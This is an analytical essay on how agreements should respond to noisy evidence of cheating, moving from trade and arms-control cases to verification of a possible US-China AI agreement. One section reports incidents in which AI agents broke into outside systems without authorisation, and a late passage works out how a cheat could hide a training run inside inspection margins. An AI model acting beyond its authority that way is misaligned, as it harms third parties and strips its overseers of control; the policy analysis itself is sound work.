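The case for rare and harsh punishment assumes that players know what their rival wants. Suppose instead there is a 5% chance that the rival cheats in every round and a 95% chance that it always complies. With a false-alarm rate of 5% and a detection rate of 50%, one alarm raises the chance that the rival is cheating to 34%. A second alarm in the next round raises it to 84%, and a third to 98%. A penalty after the first alarm would therefore hit an innocent rival about two times in three, which is a good reason to keep it small.

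A small early penalty gives an innocent rival a reason to explain itself while an explanation can still help. This is a reason not to wait for the third alarm and then punish severely, as a strict theorist might suggest. The calculation also assumes that each alarm has an independent cause, which is not always true. More pictures of the unfamiliar Soviet silos of 1973, for instance, would not have made it more likely that they held missiles.

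Violations also vary in size. Suppose a government has a 50% chance of getting caught whether it commits a small breach or a large one. In normal times it would gain 1.5 points from a small breach and 3 from a large one. Under heavy domestic pressure it would gain 5 and 6. The table shows its average gain after penalties, under a flat penalty of 8 for any breach and under a graduated penalty of 4 for a small breach and 8 for a large one.

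| Government | Small breach, flat penalty | Large breach, flat penalty | Small breach, graduated penalty | Large breach, graduated penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In normal times | −2.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Under heavy pressure | +1.0 | +2.0 | +3.0 | +2.0 |

Both the flat and the graduated penalties deter the government in normal times. Under pressure it breaks the agreement either way, but it chooses the small breach under the graduated scale and the large one under the flat scale, where the penalty is the same for both.

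A flat penalty of 12 points or more would deter every breach in the example. But if the victim loses half as many points as the rival when it punishes, a 12-point penalty would lose the victim 6 points, and the rival may doubt that the victim would accept that loss over a small breach. If the rival believes only threats of up to 8 points, the victim does better to save the full 8 for the worst violations.

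*Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Downs, 1998) concluded that when evidence is noisy, states could lower the penalty or, better, raise it and demand stronger evidence before imposing it. Cartel theorists give the same answer. But Downs added that politicians who wait for strong evidence can be accused of ignoring violations, and may end up retaliating for violations that never happened. A small, early response would let them show that they had done something.

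### Trade agreements that tolerate some breaches

For almost half a century, governments relied on weak penalties to enforce the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty that cut tariffs among its members. A government accused of a breach could veto the ruling against it, and the members authorised retaliation only once. Downs and Rocke's 1995 book *Optimal Imperfection?* argues that governments chose this weakness. Leaders knew they would occasionally face intense demands for protection from imports, such as in a severe recession, but not when. A clause allowing breaches on demand would have invited abuse, so they settled for penalties high enough to discourage frequent cheating but low enough that a government could accept them in an emergency.

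Suppose that each of two governments normally gains 2 points by breaking a trade agreement, but has a 5% chance in every round of a recession that raises the gain to 50. With a discount factor of 0.95, future cooperation is worth at most 38 points, so even the threat of permanent punishment won't stop a government in a recession from breaking the agreement, and the punishment will then end cooperation for good. An agreement enforced this way has a 13% chance of lasting 20 rounds (0.95^40). If the penalty is instead a fee of 10 points, a government gains from a breach only in a recession, and cooperation resumes afterwards. Neither side has to judge whether the other's emergency is real, because only a government that badly needs the breach will accept the fee.

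Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, fully modeled such a fee. They studied escape clauses, which let a country temporarily suspend its promises for a fee, and found that agreements with them are easier to reach and last longer when leaders cannot predict domestic pressure. If the fee is too low, countries use the clause all the time, and if it is too high, they abandon the agreement when a severe shock comes. These models fit GATT's history well, but they explain a known outcome, so they support tolerance less strongly than a successful prediction would. Rosendorff and Milner also note that the SALT arms agreements had no escape clauses. A country can compensate its partner more easily for lost steel sales than for a secret missile stockpile.

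### Proportional retaliation in the WTO

The World Trade Organization (WTO), which replaced GATT in 1995, ended the accused government's veto but limited the size of the penalty. If a government loses a case and does not comply, the winner may withdraw trade concessions equivalent to the harm it suffers, and arbitrators can set the amount. In the dispute over aircraft subsidies, they allowed the United States to impose duties on $7.5 billion of European goods a year in 2019, and the European Union on about $4 billion of American goods in 2020. The two sides suspended these duties in 2021. Retaliation therefore did not keep escalating, though it took 17 years to reach a truce.

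A penalty equal to the victim's loss may be too small to deter a breach. If a government gains 10 points from a breach and its partner loses 6, a 6-point penalty still leaves the government 4 points ahead. Some legal scholars defend this result as efficient, because the violator gains more than the victim loses. But their defense assumes that the victim notices every breach. If the victim notices only half of them, the average penalty is 3 points.

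Park (2011), in *Enforcing International Trade Agreements with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, gives a different reason for limited retaliation. In his model, two countries can secretly raise trade barriers, and each sees only its own noisy signal of what the other has done. A country that suspects cheating openly imposes a tariff. The first to do so profits until the other responds, so each country is tempted to allege cheating it never saw. That temptation disappears only if every accusation leads to a long tariff war that hurts both.

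If a neutral body such as the WTO judges the evidence instead, no country can profit by raising a false alarm. The best penalty may then be the smallest possible one, in which only the suspected violator faces a tariff, for one round. In the 2009 working-paper version, Park shows that this penalty is best if the chance of triggering a punishment after a cooperative round is below a limit. The limit is 25% when δ is one half and, by his formula, about 10% when δ is 0.95.

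When punishments are triggered much more often, as they may be with very inaccurate evidence, Park finds that the best penalty is a permanent tariff war, and that a neutral judge is then barely better than none. Weaker evidence can therefore call for a harsher penalty, contrary to the common intuition, for much the same reason that a higher false-alarm rate called for a longer price war in the cartel. The model thus supports proportional penalties only where an impartial judge has fairly good evidence. The WTO lost part of its system for judging disputes in December 2019, when the United States' blocking of appointments left the appeals body with too few members to hear cases.

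### How small violations add up

A rival who knows that small breaches draw small penalties can commit many of them. Suppose the victim permanently loses 1 point a round for each breach, and loses 20 points once if it punishes. With δ at 0.9, the victim loses 10 points over time from a single breach, so it does better to ignore it. The same is true of each later breach considered alone, but after ten breaches the victim is losing 10 points a round. It can avoid this by responding to the total number of breaches instead of the latest one, and by announcing in advance the total at which it will impose the large penalty.

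A record of good compliance doesn't prove that mild penalties work. In the early 1990s the legal scholars Abram and Antonia Chayes and others argued that states mostly keep their treaties without enforcement. They attributed most breaches to vague wording or a lack of administrative capacity, and considered talks and technical help the best response. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, replied that states choose which treaties to sign, so states that are unwilling to punish violations can still have a good record if they promise little.

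In one example, two countries would each charge a 100% tariff without a treaty. With a discount factor (δ) of 0.95, a two-period punishment supports a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5%. Deeper cuts make cheating more tempting and require longer punishments. Even permanent punishment supports a cut of only about 37%.

Downs and colleagues found that many treaties were shallow, meaning they required little change in behavior. The SALT I agreement froze American land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none, and SALT II would have let each side's nuclear weapons grow by 50% to 70%. The Washington Naval Treaty required more and was violated more. American aircraft carriers exceeded their permitted weight by about 3,000 tons, and a Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20%. In a set of environmental agreements that Downs described in 1998, the strictness of the demands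 had a correlation of 0.74 with the strength of enforcement. This shows that governments expect deep agreements to need enforcement, but it doesn't show that the enforcement works.

The INF and START treaties are hard to reconcile with this argument, because both required deep cuts without formal penalties. Downs and colleagues answered that the Soviet Union was changing so fast that it might have disarmed anyway. The later history of the INF Treaty supports their argument. Once the United States believed that Russia was cheating, the treaty gave it no penalty stronger than a complaint but milder than withdrawal.

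Their best example of successful enforcement concerns oil tankers. From 1954 to 1978, an international agreement limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but discharges were three to thirty times the limit. The rules then changed to require separate ballast tanks, and compliance became almost perfect. Port inspectors could check for the tanks, and a port could detain a ship that lacked them, which cost the operator about $20,000 a day. Illegal discharges had varied in size and been hard to see, whereas a missing tank was obvious, and a port lost very little by detaining a ship.

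### The Iran nuclear deal

In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Disputes would go through a procedure lasting about five weeks. After that, under a process known as snapback, any party could start a 30-day countdown at the UN Security Council, after which all the earlier UN sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Russia and China could not veto the return of sanctions, but Iran had warned that if sanctions returned even in part, it could stop keeping its own promises.

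Small breaches caused little trouble at first. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitored the deal, twice found in 2016 that Iran held slightly more than its permitted 130 tonnes of heavy water, a material used in some reactors. Iran shipped the surplus abroad. In May 2018 the United States left the deal and restored its own sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits.

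| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 2019 | Iran exceeds its 300-kilogram limit on enriched uranium and then the 3.67% limit on enrichment. |
| September 2019 to January 2020 | Iran drops limits on centrifuge research, resumes enrichment at its underground Fordow plant and renounces any cap on centrifuge numbers. |
| January 2020 | Britain, France and Germany open the dispute procedure but do not go to the Security Council. |
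| January to April 2021 | Iran enriches to 20%, restricts inspections and then enriches to 60%. |
| June 2025 | The IAEA's board declares Iran in breach of its inspection obligations. Israel and then the United States bomb Iranian nuclear sites. |
| August 2025 | Britain, France and Germany start the 30-day countdown. |
| September 2025 | The UN sanctions return. |

Iran presented its first steps as a graduated response to the American withdrawal. It announced a new one about every 60 days and said it could reverse them all if it got the promised economic benefits. The steps failed as pressure because the Europeans could not make their companies defy American sanctions. The trade channel they set up to help Iran completed one transaction. A graduated penalty works only if the side under pressure can remedy the complaint. Here Iran was pressing the Europeans to undo sanctions that the United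 States had imposed.

The Europeans had the opposite difficulty. Their one large penalty would probably have ended the deal, so it was out of proportion to each new Iranian step, and they held it back for six years. In October 2023 they used a smaller one, keeping some sanctions that were due to lapse. By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten weapons if enriched further. Noise was not the problem, since Iran announced its main steps and inspectors measured many of them.

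More finely graded UN penalties might have served the Europeans better in 2019, but this is far from certain. Iran was already under American sanctions, so the Europeans had little left to threaten it with. Iran could also have treated a partial return of UN sanctions as grounds for leaving the deal.

The Europeans triggered snapback when they did largely because the power to restore sanctions would have expired on 18 October 2025. In August they offered to extend the deadline if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with Washington, but they did not accept that Iran had met these terms. By the end of November Iran had cancelled an inspection arrangement it had made with the IAEA in September. The Europeans had used their last large penalty, and the inspectors still could not verify where the uranium was.

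## Do these models fit an agreement to restrain AI?

The Iran deal had written limits and inspectors, and the dispute was over what to do when Iran exceeded the limits. The United States and China have not yet agreed on written limits or inspectors for AI.

### What the two governments have agreed

On 25 September 2026, Washington announced a dialogue with Beijing "to exchange views on risks and benefits" of AI and a channel for incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Americans call it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after President Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings and that he expected the two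 sides to share their methods for testing advanced models before release.

Trump and Xi Jinping met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but he gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent said both leaders wanted humans involved in every military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). As of 21 November, neither the September agreement nor the November announcements limited what either country may build or gave either a way to check, so monitoring cannot detect a violation until the two governments define one.

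### Rounds, losses, payoffs and players

The repeated game assumes that the players will meet many times, but AI may advance too quickly for that. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a scenario in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in 18 months. If two states checked on each other every three months, they would have about six rounds, which can be enough for cooperation. If each round has a one-in-six chance of being the last, the discount factor δ is 0.83. Cooperation requires 0.5 under perfect monitoring and 0.71 with the shared alarm of the earlier examples.

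Irreversible losses are a more serious problem. In the standard game a victim of cheating earns 0 once and then responds. Suppose instead that a violation which goes unnoticed for long enough gives the cheat 5 points in every later round, while one that the rival notices in time leaves both with 1. If q is now the chance of detection in time, cheating does not pay when q × 1 + (1 − q) × 5 is at most 3, or

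q ≥ (T − R) / (T − P) = ½.

This is the fraction that the discount factor had to exceed in the first section. Here the discount factor drops out because the gain and the loss both last forever, so more patience doesn't help. Deterrence depends instead on the chance of detection within the response window.

The payoffs are also changing, so a state that values an agreement this year may prefer a race the next. In September Trump was reluctant to add guardrails, but two months later he announced some. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, his Commerce Department tightened controls meant to keep Chinese firms from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, analysts said Beijing was ready to respond to further restrictions with its own.

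Neither state is a single player. Trump told Xi that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. But the Democrats had just won both chambers of Congress, and Trump's cabinet disagreed about selling chips to China. Private companies also build most of the leading American models, so a company could break a promise that its government meant to keep.

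### A response window that shrinks

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a 36-month pause between a leader and a follower that is six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's discoveries, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower catches up. A follower that secretly resumed work at the start of the pause would therefore need 12 months, rather than six, to reach the leader's frozen position. Gan treats this catch-up time as the response window, assuming at first that the leader can restart immediately.

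In Gan's model, the leader proposes a level of monitoring at each review date, and both sides pay for it if the follower accepts. Each side then either pauses its programme or secretly advances it. If one cheats and monitoring reveals it within the window, the other can restart its own programme, and the two race.

| Outcome for a country | Gan's symbol | Standard symbol | Payoff in his example |
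|---|---|---|---|
| It advances secretly and gets no answer | T | T | 3.2 |
| Both pause | C | R | 2.5 |
| Both race | R | P | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | S | S | 0.6 |

Each country values survival at 1 and control of the technology at 4, and it expects half the control unless one side breaks out. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one develops AI and 40% if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. If both pause, each country's payoff is therefore 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5.

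Deterrence requires a 32% chance of detection, which is (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0). At the start of the pause, the inspectors have 12 months to catch a cheat, so monitoring that would take 31 months on average to do so is enough.

The window then shrinks even though neither side's AI improves, because both keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months in the example. A secret programme that starts later has more chips, so it catches up sooner.

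| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Average time to a finding that deters cheating (months) | Payoff after paying for monitoring | Better than racing (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 31 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 27 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 22 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 19 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 15 | 0.70 | No |

Each country gains 1.5 points from mutual restraint and will give up no more than that for monitoring. By Gan's figures, 1.5 points is enough for adequate monitoring only if the window is at least 6.89 months long. The window becomes shorter than that at month 18.9, after which both countries would rather race than give up the points that monitoring requires.

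Different inputs move this date a long way.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can be supported |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both verifiably do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |
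| The two are equal, and a lead worth 12 months of full-speed work is decisive | 12.4 |

Gan presents the inputs as illustrative and writes that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, so the 18.9 months is not a forecast of how long a real agreement would last. The shrinking window is a more robust result because it requires only that computing power keeps growing during the pause while both sides' AI stays frozen. An agreement could counter this shrinkage by limiting new chips as well as research.

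The example also assumes that being overtaken is itself a disaster. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the frozen leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final milestone first, in month 39.6. In that case, a breakout succeeds only if the follower can use its temporary lead, for instance to sabotage the leader's programme.

A side that isn't deterred from cheating will probably get away with it, because at 32% detection, 68% of breakouts succeed. A government unsure of its rival's motives might want fewer than 10% to succeed, but that would take more than three times as much monitoring as either side is willing to buy, even at the start.

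### If some findings are false

In Gan's model, every finding is true. If monitoring also produced a false finding in 1% of months, the chance of at least one false finding during a 36-month pause would be 1 − 0.99³⁶, or about 30%.

If a false finding ends the pause and starts a race, a country that complies can expect only 0.70 × 2.5 + 0.30 × 1.0, or about 2.04. Complying is now worth less, so cheating is more tempting, and the chance of detection needed to deter it rises from 32% to 53%. The countries would also spend less on monitoring. The most monitoring they would pay for catches a cheat within the first 12 months only 44% of the time, even counting false findings that happen to hit a real cheat. Because this is below 53%, the agreement fails from the first day. It could still begin if monitoring cost half as much.

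This extension is harsh, because a race that starts in month 30 follows 30 months of safety research and should be less dangerous than one that starts immediately. The extension also assumes the most drastic response to a finding. Gan acknowledges that false findings and private monitoring could make agreement harder, while repeated renewals could make it easier.

### When the danger itself deters cheating

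The agreement in Gan's example depends on the threat to restart. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that may hold back mainly because they fear a disaster that would end profits for both. Fudenberg and Koh suggest the results might also apply to the United States and China.

Each firm chooses at every moment how fast to develop, from a full stop to full speed. Safety research advances at a fixed, slower speed. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both firms face a risk of disaster. Until then, a firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's. Firms can race, or they can pace themselves by moving only as fast as safety research does.

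In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the equilibria depend on the risk of disaster. This example uses the growth and discount rates from one of their figures. Safety advances at half of full speed, one unit of capability raises a firm's profit at a rate of 2, and one unit of its rival's capability lowers it at a rate of 1. If the risk is below 0.5 per unit of time, the firms cannot sustain joint pacing. Between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both equilibria, so the firms could end up in either. Above 1, racing no matter what is not an equilibrium, because a firm would gain by slowing down even if its rival never did.

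In that version each firm sees the other's progress. Fudenberg and Koh also let firms hide new models until they deploy them. A firm can then race in secret until its rival finds out and keep its lead afterward. The last column of the table applies their formula to the example.

| Risk of disaster once ahead of safety | Longest concealment at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Pacing fails at any length |
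| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any length |

(A firm at full speed gains one unit of capability per unit of time.)

At moderate risk, pacing requires rivals to discover each other's progress quickly, so Fudenberg and Koh suggest outside evaluators who track a company's unreleased models. At high risk, pacing needs no monitoring. But the model assumes that monitoring is never wrong. In the moderate-risk cases, firms punish any departure by racing forever, so one false report of a departure would end restraint.

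Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, reach a similar conclusion about danger. They propose fitting AI chips with a tamper-resistant processor that can prove how an owner has used the chip or block forbidden uses. To judge whether such an agreement would last, they set the value of mutual restraint at 1 and the value of losing a race, or of catastrophe, at 0. If W is the value of winning, d the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and w the chance that the first side to cheat wins, the agreement is stable when

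W × (1 − d) × w < 1.

With W at 1.5 and d at 10%, cheating is worthwhile only if the first mover has more than a 74% chance of winning. Aarne and Petrie consider such odds unlikely if the chips expose cheating quickly. But the threshold drops to 56% if winning is worth twice as much as restraint.

When the condition holds, the game is a stag hunt, in which neither side wants to cheat a rival it trusts. Noise does less harm in a stag hunt than in Gan's game, which is a prisoner's dilemma. If a false finding, which has a 30% chance of occurring, again leads to a race that each side is equally likely to win, the limit falls from 74% to 67%. The agreement survives for a state that puts its chances of winning at 60%, although the calculation leaves out the cost of monitoring.

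Aarne and Petrie assume that any detected cheating destroys the agreement. They concede that real states would face a range of suspicious acts, such as refusing a single inspection, and that whether an agreement lasts may depend on how well states handle these cases.

The models disagree about whether the danger of a race deters cheating. In Aarne and Petrie's model and in Fudenberg and Koh's, a dangerous enough race makes cheating unattractive. In Gan's model, the victim chooses whether to respond to cheating, and it won't if it fears the race enough. His simulation gives a full race an 80% chance of catastrophe. At that level of risk, the leader would not restart development during the first six months of the pause even if it found cheating, so a follower could cheat without fear of retaliation. Safety research later makes a race more survivable, which makes the leader's threat to restart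 credible, and cooperation is possible from month 6.1 to month 10.4. The disagreement between the models matters most when one government thinks AI is far more dangerous than the other does, because the more frightened government is then easier to exploit.

### How people behave in an AI race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports how 338 people recruited online played an AI race game in pairs. Each player took the role of a company and chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. A Safe choice moved the player forward one step, and an Unsafe choice one and a half. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of ending the game. The player in front at the end won 100 points but could lose everything. The probability of that loss rose with the winner's share of Unsafe choices, to a maximum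 of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

The researchers had predicted that people would play Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that a person's attitude to risk would matter. The data supported neither prediction. One possible reason, given the rules, is that a single Unsafe move against a rival that always plays Safe wins a nine-round race by half a step and carries at most a 10% chance of losing everything. Players therefore had a strong reason to play Unsafe once more than their rival, even in the riskiest group.

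The rival's last move did predict Unsafe play. For a player who was level with the rival and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than players who were ahead. The researchers found these patterns only after their planned tests had failed, and they warn against reading them as cause and effect.

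Players in the experiment saw every move correctly, so there was no noise. The payoffs also differed from those of an arms agreement. Two Unsafe players earned 2 points each per round and two Safe players only 1, so the per-round payoffs alone would make the game a deadlock. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about forgiveness, but it does suggest how a false report could do harm. A player who wrongly believes that the rival has played Unsafe or pulled ahead has the same reasons to take risks as one who is right.

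### AI agents that act without authorisation

In 2026 AI companies disclosed several incidents in which their AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into outside computer systems that nobody had told them to attack. In game-theory terms, such an intrusion is an implementation error. The standard models hold the error rate ε constant, but here it grows with the number of agents. If a country ran 10,000 agents and each had a one-in-a-million chance per day of causing an intrusion, the chance of at least one in a month would be about 26%. With 100,000 agents it would be 95%. Agents that share a flaw may also fail together, which would look more like a deliberate campaign than an accident.

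A rival that traces such an intrusion correctly can still misread it, because the evidence shows what happened and whose agent did it, but not whether the government ordered it. Similarly, if agents used a company's chips for a training run that an agreement forbade, an inspector would report a real violation by a state that had meant to comply. Better instruments would not prevent this error, because they would improve detection and the mistake is about intent.

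Contrition works only if the side at fault knows about its mistake, and a government may first learn of the intrusion from its victim. The incident channel could help if a government used it before being accused. Suppose a rival thinks that one intrusion in five is deliberate, and that governments promptly report 90% of their accidents but only 10% of the attacks they ordered. After a prompt report, the rival should put the chance that the intrusion was deliberate at about 3%. If it has to discover the intrusion unaided, it should put the chance at 69%.

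This fails if governments learn to report their attacks as accidents. If they reported attacks as accidents as often as they reported real accidents, a report would leave the rival's estimate at one in five. The two governments would then need evidence that is harder to fake than an apology, such as the agent's activity records, but those may reveal how a company builds its most advanced systems. Coe and Vaynman found the same danger of openness in arms inspections. The September statements provide a channel for "SI incidents" in the American wording and "AI incidents" in the Chinese. Neither the statements nor Bessent's speech commits a government to hand over activity records.

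## How should an AI agreement respond to ambiguous evidence of cheating?

Suppose the United States and China have agreed to limit the training of new AI models, and inspectors find that a data centre drew more power last month than its declared work would require. Its operator may have hidden a banned training run, or the cooling system may have used extra power during a heatwave. The two governments have to decide how to respond before anyone knows which.

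### What one alarm proves

In the example from the section on penalties, a rival has a 5% chance of cheating, and a check catches half of all cheating but raises a false alarm 5% of the time when the rival is complying. One alarm raises the chance that the rival is cheating to 34%, and a second raises it to 84%.

Out of 1,000 countries, 50 would be cheating and 950 complying. One check would flag an average of 25 cheats and 47.5 honest countries. A second check of those 72.5, using a different method of the same accuracy, would flag 12.5 of the cheats but only 2.4 of the honest countries.

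A clean second check is weaker evidence than a second alarm. The check misses half of all cheating, so the other 12.5 cheats would pass it, along with about 45 honest countries, and the chance of cheating falls only to 22%. It takes four clean results in a row after an alarm to bring that chance back below 5%.

The answer also depends on how suspicious a government already was. One that saw a 20% chance of cheating before a single alarm would put it at 71% afterward. Two governments can therefore interpret the same alarm correctly and still disagree about how likely cheating is.

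### Two alarms from one source

The 84% figure is valid only if the two checks go wrong for unrelated reasons. A power meter that reads too high today will probably read too high tomorrow, so its second alarm adds little evidence to the first.

Let c be the chance that whatever caused the first alarm also causes the second, whether or not the country is cheating. Otherwise, the second check is independent of the first. The chance of a second alarm is then c + 0.5(1 − c) for a cheating country and c + 0.05(1 − c) for an honest one.

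| Chance that the second alarm just repeats the first (c) | Second alarm if cheating | Second alarm if honest | Chance of cheating after two alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% | 84% |
| 10% | 55% | 14.5% | 67% |
| 50% | 75% | 52.5% | 43% |
| 90% | 95% | 90.5% | 36% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 34% |

Even a one-in-ten chance that the same fault triggers both alarms makes the second alarm much weaker evidence of cheating. An honest country seldom sets off a second alarm independently, so most of its second alarms come from the shared fault.

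In AI monitoring, one wrong assumption could cause a series of false alarms. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called compute accounting, in which a data centre declares the jobs it has run and inspectors check whether they add up to what its chips could have done. Chips never reach their theoretical maximum, so inspectors have to assume some level of efficiency. If they assume 50% and an honest operator managed only 40%, a fifth of the expected computing will seem to be missing. The same apparent shortfall will recur every month, at every site that works the same way, until somebody corrects the assumption. The paper suggests that inspectors use an efficiency that operators can reach in practice, and help operators reach it.

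They count six largely independent ways to check on a country:

- security features built into AI chips
- devices that tap the traffic between chips
- sensors that measure such things as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

A high power reading followed by an engineer's report of a secret project would be nearly independent alarms. A whistleblower and an interviewed colleague may only be repeating the same office rumour, particularly if staff know inspectors suspect their site. Payments to whistleblowers could also encourage false allegations, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only for allegations that can be independently confirmed. Many of the technical systems do not exist yet or still need serious testing, so nobody knows their false-alarm rates or how likely several are to fail together.

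### What the existing proposals provide

An appendix to the same report gives the fullest list of responses to inconclusive evidence. Baker and colleagues arrange them from mild to severe:

1. Ask for clarification.
2. Investigate the suspected site, staff or activity more closely than would be practical everywhere. The cost also gives operators a reason to keep their records in order.
3. Use more intrusive checks. A routine test might reveal only whether a site complies, but investigators could ask for more detail and eventually read the code.
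4. In extreme cases, switch off some or all of the country's AI clusters during the investigation.
5. Impose part of a penalty, or a penalty with some probability, so that a country can't assemble a large violation from many doubtful ones.

The list has no deadlines. It also doesn't say how strong the evidence must be for each response.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that sets deadlines for responding to complaints. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want to halt progress towards superintelligence, AI that far surpasses humans at every mental task, because they think it could cause human extinction. Their draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. A country that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours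 and explain itself within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the explanation does not settle the matter, the accuser can request a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site at short notice. The host must open the site within 24 hours of the inspection's approval, but need not accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

An Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, and at first its only members are the United States and China. Either can therefore block an inspection on its own territory. The other could then use a separate article, which lets a country with "credible evidence" of a forbidden project take "Protective Actions" by itself. These include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes. The draft calls them a last resort, to be used after sanctions and an appeal to the UN except in emergencies, but it does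 not define "credible evidence". If one alarm were enough, about two in three of these actions would target an innocent country.

The draft also presumes that any unauthorised development beyond its limits aims at superintelligence. A country could therefore face the same response for a company that broke the rules without the government's knowledge as for a deliberate state programme.

The other proposals cover doubtful evidence in less detail. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) explains how countries could locate AI chips, confirm that known chips are not doing a large training run, and make sure that evaluators test the right model, but it does not cover enforcement.

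The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, each side would send auditors to the other's licensed data centres, and the planners estimate that they could find 98.5% of existing chips. Inspectors who later found an untraced chip could not immediately tell whether it was a new violation or part of the missing 1.5%. The plan prepares in detail for the deal's collapse, but governments would have to handle lesser disputes case by case.

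Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends that an agreement last five years and let a country withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The notice period is based on how quickly a country outside the agreement could compete if it suddenly acquired enough chips, since the fastest large AI data centre so far took about four months to build. Finke does not say how to respond to suspected cheating, and assumes that a violation is punished mainly by damage to the violator's reputation, a penalty that works only if other countries believe the accusation.

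Withdrawal is a poor answer to a suspected violation. The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing country must hand over or disable its large chip clusters. In Gan's example of a pause, the response window starts at 12 months and then shrinks. A victim that had to give a year's notice before restarting its own programme would therefore be too late, and even four months' notice would use up a third of the initial window. But a long notice period leaves time to discover that an accusation was false. An agreement can keep that advantage if it lets a victim resume some of its own work without leaving.

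### A sequence of responses

The theory suggests ordering the responses so that each is more burdensome than the last and requires stronger evidence. The table adds up the time the full sequence would take. The five days for sharing evidence and one day for site access come from the draft treaty, and the other times are assumptions.

| Response | Days it takes | Days since the alarm |
|---|---|---|
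| Share the evidence | 5 | 5 |
| Compare it with a tolerance band | 0 | 5 |
| Carry out a challenge inspection | 15 | 20 |
| Pause the suspected site | 30 | 50 |
| Restart in proportion to the violation | 60 | 110 |
| Return to full cooperation | 4 to 8 clean monthly checks | |

If the checks are monthly and each catches a cheat half the time, the first alarm comes after two months on average, and the victim's own programme would be running again about five and a half months after the violation began. In Gan's example, the window two years into the pause is still slightly longer than that, but the victim would restart too late if the first few checks missed the violation.

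Contrition fails when the accused government does not know what its accuser saw. If it has seen the power reading, it can look for the cause. If one of its companies is to blame, it can admit this and accept a penalty, as the Soviet Union did over its undismantled missile launchers. The US-Soviet commission in Geneva shows that such exchanges can work when they are private. But a cheating government can use them to learn what its rival's instruments detect, and then invent a story that fits. The accuser should therefore base its case on instruments that both sides can read, and use secret intelligence mainly to decide where to look.

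A **tolerance band** is the threshold from the arms-race example, which kept two honest states out of a spiral as long as they responded only to the amount above it. Applying the band takes no extra time, but a cheat will try to stay just inside it, and with AI that may leave a lot of room. Suppose a country has the equivalent of a million Nvidia H100 chips, each performing about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and inspectors can account for their use to within 1%. A cheat could hide its work in that margin and reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in little more than a day. If the limit were 10²⁷, it would need about three years. A band this wide can therefore support a ban on enormous training runs but not a limit as low as 10²⁴. The band should also apply to the running total, so that a country can't use the full margin again every month.

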